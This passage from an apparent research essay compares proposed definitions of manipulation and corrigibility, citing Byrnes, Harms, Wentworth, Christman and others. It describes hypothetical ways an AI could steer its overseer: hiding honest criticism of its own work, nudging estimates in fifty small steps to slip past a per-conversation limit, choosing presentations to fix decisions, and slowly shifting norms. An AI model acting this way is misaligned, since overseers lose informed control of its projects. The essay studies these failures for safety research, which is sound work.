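Byrnes objected to Harms's baseline because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, rather than their plans for getting them. He wants to prevent an AI from changing how much someone cares about pigs, as it might by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering, but not from changing their plan to go to a shop by telling them it is closed. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection.

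The distinction is harder to apply to the pigs example than to the shop example. Someone who already cares about all suffering but didn't know that pigs suffer learns a fact from the story and changes their plans, while someone who never cared about animals may come away with a new value. The AI can tell both people the same true story, so it would have to know what each of them cared about beforehand to tell which effect it was having.

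Another commenter proposes that an AI should only have to be honest when it helps people predict the results of their actions, but should need explicit consent to change their preferences. For example, the commenter would probably agree to let an AI make salads more enjoyable than burgers, but would want it to ask first.

Consent gives only limited protection against manipulation. Others in the discussion point out that some clients of coaches and therapists consent to influence and later feel manipulated. These clients consented based on what they expected of the adviser's character and skill, and their consent did not cover everything the adviser might do.

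### Protection from other people

A present-moment baseline would let an AI protect its overseer from a propagandist, but an AI can also use protection as a pretext for controlling what the overseer knows. If two of ten incoming messages are manipulative, the AI could block those two to protect the overseer, but also block three honest criticisms of its own work. The overseer can't tell what is missing by reading the five remaining messages, but could check with a list of everything the AI blocked.

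### Fifty small steps

Suppose a rule allows the AI to shift the overseer's estimate by at most one percentage point per conversation. The AI can then raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 in fifty conversations without breaking the rule. After ten conversations, continuing and stopping look equally good to the overseer, and after eleven, the overseer continues projects without examining them. By the fiftieth, the overseer values an unexamined project at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, although its expected value is still −2.

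A limit on the total shift would prevent this, but it would also prevent learning. A full briefing on a good project moves the estimate from 0.4 to 1 in one step. We therefore can't judge whether the AI has deferred by the size of a change.

A better check follows from Bayes's rule. An overseer who interprets evidence correctly can't expect their estimate to rise on average. If the estimate starts at 0.4, it can reach 0.9 for at most 0.4/0.9 of projects, or about 44%, and only if it falls to 0 for all the others. An auditor who found that it reached 0.9 for 80% of projects would know that something was misleading the overseer, without finding fault with any single conversation.

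This check has two gaps. The selective briefing passes it when the overseer knows the AI's policy, since the overseer's average estimate stays at 0.4. The check also doesn't apply to values, because Bayes's rule doesn't limit how someone's values change.

In a discussion of Harms's proposal, a commenter suggested that each instruction should permit the AI a normal amount of influence over the user. An AI asked to teach someone philosophy could then affect their views about as much as a typical teacher would. Harms found the idea promising but worried about how the AI would use that influence. If a propagandist rewarded AIs for giving their users certain values, the AI might use its permitted influence to do so.

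Byrnes is most concerned about gradual change of this sort. He imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to respect social norms. Most people today would reject a future in which machines kept everyone permanently blissful, so the AI does not impose one. But its conversations could slowly shift the norms until people accepted that future, even though the AI followed the norms in force at every stage. Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, because the AI might notice the pattern in its own behaviour and disapprove of it.

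### Deferring without doubt, and predicting without steering

Assistance games make an AI defer by making it uncertain about what the overseer wants. Clark describes Elliott Thornley's alternative, which does not require this uncertainty. Thornley's agent would have incomplete preferences and be neutral between trajectory lengths, so it would not favour running for longer over shutting down sooner. It could be certain of its goal, even wrongly, and still have no reason to resist shutdown. But it shares a weakness with indifference methods, because its neutrality also gives it no reason to inform the overseer.

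Accurate prediction creates a different difficulty, because an AI that knows how the overseer will respond to each presentation of a project also chooses the decision when it chooses the presentation. Suppose there are twenty complete and honest ways to present the project, and the overseer would continue it after nine of them and stop it after eleven. An AI that picks one at random leaves a 45% chance of continuing. An AI that can predict the overseer's response to each one can make that chance 0 or 100%.

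An AI needs to understand people to explain things to them, so making it ignorant of them would not be a good solution. A definition could instead restrict how the AI uses its predictions about people. For example, it could predict which presentations the overseer would understand, then choose among those at random.

Prediction doesn't determine what an AI should do when its overseers disagree. One comment on the essay compares a powerful AI to a trusted translator who takes a bus full of strangers around Italy. Even if the translator could read every passenger's mind, there would be no single correct route, and the translator's own preferences would influence where they went.

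### The six accounts compared

The table shows how the six main accounts fare against the nine conditions. The column for Harms describes what his measure was meant to reward, leaving aside the sign error that led him to abandon it.

| Condition | Indifference | Assistance games | Shutdown instructability | Harms's measure | Informed choice (Tarsney) | Motive (Christiano, Shah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
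| Says whose decision counts, and when | Partly: whoever controls the approved channel | Partly: one person with fixed values | Partly: one overseer, when they make the request | Partly: one overseer, in the present | No | Partly: the current user |
| Separates counsel from manipulation | No | No | Partly: only for decisions about shutdown | No | Partly: misses threats | Partly: good advisers also aim at decisions |
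| Covers selective truth and silence | No | Partly: only if the AI models the overseer correctly | No | Yes | Partly: not silence | Partly: only if the AI has a stake |
| Covers values as well as beliefs | Partly: incentives but not side effects | No | No | Yes | Partly: unclear once values have changed | Yes |
| Works without knowing the values | Yes | Partly: the AI must consider the true values possible | No | Partly: needs a rough idea of them | Partly: the AI must predict informed choices | Partly: Armstrong disputes it |
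| Allows protection from others | Partly: gives no reason to protect | Yes | Yes | Partly: only with a present-moment baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Holds over repeated interaction | No | No | No | No | Partly: only if values stay the same | No |
| Is testable | Partly: incentives but not side effects | Partly: nobody can check the AI's whole prior | Partly: needs the overseer's utility | No | Partly: costly and approximate | Partly: the AI may recognise the test |
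| Survives accurate prediction | Yes | No | Partly: the AI obeys but can choose the briefing | Yes | Partly: the AI may steer people to the predicted choice | Partly: the AI may regard its steering as help |

Some of these entries are debatable. Shutdown instructability fails the criterion on knowledge of the human's values because its algorithm needs them, but an examiner who knew those values could apply the definition to an AI that didn't. Harms's measure covers both beliefs and values because misleading someone reduces their power, a separate factor from the similarity score, which falls when their values are changed. But the measure doesn't distinguish counsel, such as a philosophy lesson, from manipulation, such as brainwashing.

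Combining accounts could fill some of the gaps, but the conditions are in tension. For example, indifference works without knowledge of the overseer's values, but adding a duty to inform the overseer would require the AI to understand those values.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes furthest in combining objectives. Its abstract claims "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which limits the claim to that game. The paper's truthfulness objective still permits silence, so it does not provide a definition that meets all nine conditions.

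### Byrnes's argument that no such definition exists

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests a deeper reason for these failures. Byrnes thinks that manipulation may have no precise definition of the kind that AI alignment needs, which is one that still holds when a powerful AI looks for loopholes or comes to understand the world in different terms. His argument has four steps:

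1. People ordinarily think of a decision as someone's own if it starts with their free will, which they picture as having no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed.
2. No such uncaused will exists. Ahmed's decisions and deepest desires have causes in his biology and surroundings, whether or not Bob is involved.
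3. A capable AI will eventually form accurate beliefs about people. The better it can predict them, the less use it has for the idea that some of their choices begin with them.
4. If the AI's wish to avoid manipulation depends on that idea, the wish will stop restraining its plans.

Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks. The person can decide not to think about where the rocks will end up, but it makes no sense to talk of letting the rocks fulfil themselves. He expects that an AI that understood people well enough would increasingly see them the same way, as systems that respond predictably to its actions.

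Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" often differ mainly in whether the speaker approves. People skilled at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. His example is the book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which would sell less well if its title mentioned manipulation, even though it would teach the same techniques. An AI could likewise shift people's norms towards its own goal and regard this as helpful counsel.

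Byrnes himself raises the objection that people share these confused ideas about free will and still manage to help each other, so perhaps an early AI would develop the same ideas and do a great deal of useful work with them. A mistaken intuition can be harmless. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, but a NASA engineer who has this impression can still plan a lunar trajectory. Byrnes finds the comparison discouraging, however, because the engineer ignores the impression when calculating the trajectory. An AI that calculated how to influence people might similarly ignore its idea of manipulation.

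### Testing the argument on the briefings

The button example can count as manipulation without an uncaused will. Ahmed would not have pressed the button if he had known what it did, and Bob lied to get him to press it. Both are causal claims that a perfect predictor could check more accurately than anyone else, so better prediction makes this notion of manipulation easier to apply. A commenter on the essay similarly describes deception entirely in terms of one agent's preferences and another's false beliefs.

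Byrnes replied that a single example might not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will still affects the whole concept. He also said that he meant his account of free will to open readers to the possibility that no definition exists, and that his main evidence was his survey of proposed definitions. The argument from free will therefore explains why a definition may be hard to find, but it does not prove that none exists.

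The definitions researchers use in experiments don't mention free will either. Akbulut and colleagues could look for manipulative techniques in Gemini's messages without deciding whether the human will has causes.

Byrnes's claim about approval is also much stronger for influence on values, which is his main concern, than for influence on beliefs. Neither the full briefing nor the selective one changes the overseer's values, and by those values the full briefing serves the overseer better, whatever anyone calls the two briefings. If the AI instead persuades the overseer to value bad projects, the verdict depends on whether we judge by the old values or the new ones.

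Some proposals in his survey try to define agency without an uncaused will. In Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", an observer treats something as an agent if they can predict the result it will bring about but not the steps it will take. The definition depends on the observer's limited knowledge, but so does the concept of temperature, which someone who could track every particle would not need. Byrnes objects that if an AI brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips, that person could still pursue them with clever, unpredictable plans. The person would then have full Vingean agency, even though the goal came from the AI.

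He also rejects rules that limit an AI's overall impact, because good advice can affect someone's life as much as manipulation can. He thinks game theory helps little because it usually takes people's goals as given.

Jacob Cannell has argued that AIs should aim to empower people. Byrnes reads him as hoping that an AI would learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself and then apply the idea to humans. Byrnes doubts this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips only needs to keep its goal fixed, whereas people are still working out what they want. Cannell replied that empowering people differs from not manipulating them, and that an AI might sometimes empower people best by manipulating them. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

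### Whether a mind's own parts must avoid manipulation

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a precise concept probably does exist, because any general intelligence would need it internally. A mind solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones and assigning them to different instances of its problem-solving machinery. Each instance could often achieve its own subgoal more easily by overwriting another's. If they all did so, the mind could never complete a complicated plan. Wentworth concludes that a working general intelligence must contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts, and guesses that different minds would converge on the same form. He admits that the argument doesn't establish what that form is.

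Byrnes tested this with an example in which he has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater so that he looks nice when he goes out. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. The part of his mind working on drying does not solve the problem by deleting the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no separate modules of this kind. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where the eye focuses on one area while the rest remains in the background. The goal of looking nice stays active while he thinks about drying, so he rejects the hottest setting. An AI could similarly keep its overseer's wishes in mind and reject ideas that would upset the overseer, but Byrnes already considered that the obvious approach.

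Wentworth thought the example missed the danger. Taking over the attention devoted to the other goal might help to dry the sweater, though deleting that goal would not. People do often become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes answered that they later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn to avoid it.

Another commenter defended Wentworth's argument even for a mind that works on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food will set a reminder but won't make themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more, although both actions influence their later self. A different commenter suggested that a mind might avoid the second kind of influence by limiting the options each part can consider. The part that plans a trip to the shop can choose to turn left at the lights, for example, but can't choose to make the person want nothing except going to the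 shop.

Wentworth's argument makes it plausible that minds contain useful restraints, but those restraints may not amount to deference. The parts of a mind serve the same person, so influence between them is bad when it damages that person's wider plans. We don't have to ask whether a subgoal has the right to make its own decisions, but an overseer does have that right. An AI could satisfy the kind of restraint that Wentworth describes and still take the decision away from the overseer by steering them to a better outcome.

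### A confused concept with a precise neighbour

In a further reply, a commenter argues that Byrnes discards too much. The commenter points out that control theory precisely defines one part of "wanting". A system controls for something if it acts to reduce the gap between the actual state and a target state, as a thermostat does with temperature. This description doesn't require an uncaused will, and we can still ask what caused the thermostat to have that target. The commenter thinks much of the ordinary vocabulary, including corrigibility, can be kept in the same way.

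Byrnes agreed that an everyday concept can be an incoherent bundle of associations even if a similar, mathematically precise concept captures many of them. He thinks there is no answer to whether the everyday word "really" refers to the precise concept. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended free will as compatible with causation in a 1984 book, then wondered in a 2015 preface whether he should have advised people to abandon the term.

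For AI safety, the neighbouring concept must give the right results when an AI optimises for it, but it doesn't need to match everything people mean by "manipulation". Harms's formula for power was precise but failed this test. Researchers therefore need to test candidates on cases like the briefings, even when the definitions seem natural.

### Autonomy without an uncaused will

Compatibilist philosophers have long tried to explain how a decision can be someone's own even though it has causes. Two of their accounts can be used to test Byrnes's argument, because neither requires an uncaused will.

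In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) looked at how a person's desires relate to each other. He described one drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so he takes it against his own will. A second addict wants the drug and is content to act on that desire. Frankfurt says the second addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his craving has the same physical causes as the first addict's.

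Frankfurt's test gives too little protection against manipulation by an AI. An overseer who believes a briefing that oversells a project passes the test, because they fully endorse their desire to continue good projects and are wrong only about which projects are good. An overseer whose values an AI has thoroughly changed also passes, because the AI will have changed which desires they endorse. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result because he did not think it mattered where a person's desires came from.

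In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) argued that a person's autonomy with respect to a desire depends on how the desire formed. On his account, the person is autonomous if they did not resist the desire's development when they attended to the process, or would not have resisted it if they had attended to it. They must also be minimally rational and not deceiving themselves, and nothing may have impaired their ability to reflect.

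Christman's account concerns desires, but we can extend it to decisions by considering whether the overseer would object if they saw how the AI had influenced them:

| What the AI did | Would the overseer object on seeing how? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a full briefing | No | It is worth 4, the most available |
| Gave the selective briefing | Yes | A stricter test would have been worth 4 instead of 0 |
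| Stayed silent about what it knew | Yes | A full briefing would have been worth 4 instead of 0 |
| Taught philosophy at the overseer's request | Probably not | The overseer asked for the arguments |
| Raised their estimate in fifty small steps | Yes, if they see all fifty together | Each conversation pushed the estimate the same way |

These verdicts are better than those of most of the six accounts, and they don't depend on an uncaused will. Whether someone would object to a process is a fact about how they would respond to information. An AI that predicts people better could determine this more accurately, so the notion remains usable as the AI's knowledge of people improves.

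Its weakness is the requirement that nothing has impaired the person's ability to reflect. An AI that had soothed Alice's worries about her diet might also have made her less inclined to question how it did so. To rule this out, we need to know which influences impair reflection and which improve it, and that is close to the original question of how to tell manipulation from counsel. Designers could list clear impairments, such as exhaustion, intoxication and missing information, but an AI might find others.

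An AI could also search for influences that pass the test. Suppose 1,000 possible conversations would each make someone want a future full of pink ponies, but the person would object to 990 of them on seeing how they worked. The AI then uses one of the other ten. Two commenters on Byrnes's essay disagree about a case like this. One thinks that if an honest AI can persuade someone using only methods the person accepts, that person must actually like the idea of pink ponies. The other replies that the person's acceptance of the methods is already part of the AI's plan, and he expects the result to be severe manipulation when viewed from outside that plan.

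### Letting other possible selves judge

They differ on which version of the person should judge the influence. A proposal from the Alignment Research Center would consult many versions. A commenter on the essay, who has low confidence in their own summary, says the AI would consider every action it could take and the long-term future self the person would become after each one. It would take an action only if all these future selves, on the whole, approved of it.

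Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would want the world filled with paperclips. The future self who saw it would approve, but most of the person's possible future selves never see it, and they reject that future when they ask an honest AI what it looks like. The converted self's approval therefore isn't enough to justify the conversion.

The result depends on how much weight each possible self gets. In the commenter's example, one experience would raise how much someone values cats relative to dogs by 1, and no experience would lower it. If the selves with the experience and the selves without it get equal weight, the combined view moves by 0.5. If the experience is so contrived that few of the possible actions lead to it, the combined view hardly moves. Designers would have to choose these weights, and the person's present values might not determine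 the choice.

The commenter also notes that people living under this arrangement may seem to themselves to have less power. The AI might refuse something the actual overseer would approve because other possible versions of the overseer would not. The proposal may be a good standard for judging influence on values, but an AI that followed it for every decision would defer to hypothetical overseers instead of the one who gave the instruction.

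Another commenter would rely on people's own judgment about which ways of changing their views to trust, drawing on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Under this principle, someone who expects careful study to lead them to give a claim a probability of 0.7 should give it 0.7 already. The principle doesn't hold for every process. A person who knows that drinking will make them confident about their driving has no reason to be confident now. The commenter calls a process "legitimate" if the principle holds for it, and proposes training a fast AI to predict the conclusions people would reach through a slower process they trust.

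This fits the way many people think about heroin, which they avoid even though they know they would want more of it after trying it. But the principle doesn't specify which processes are legitimate, and the commenter expects a full account of them to be as complex as human values. Byrnes found "legitimate" more helpful than "non-manipulative", but it still wasn't the precise definition he was looking for. He also had no idea how to give an AI such an abstract goal, a problem that would remain even if philosophers agreed on the definition.
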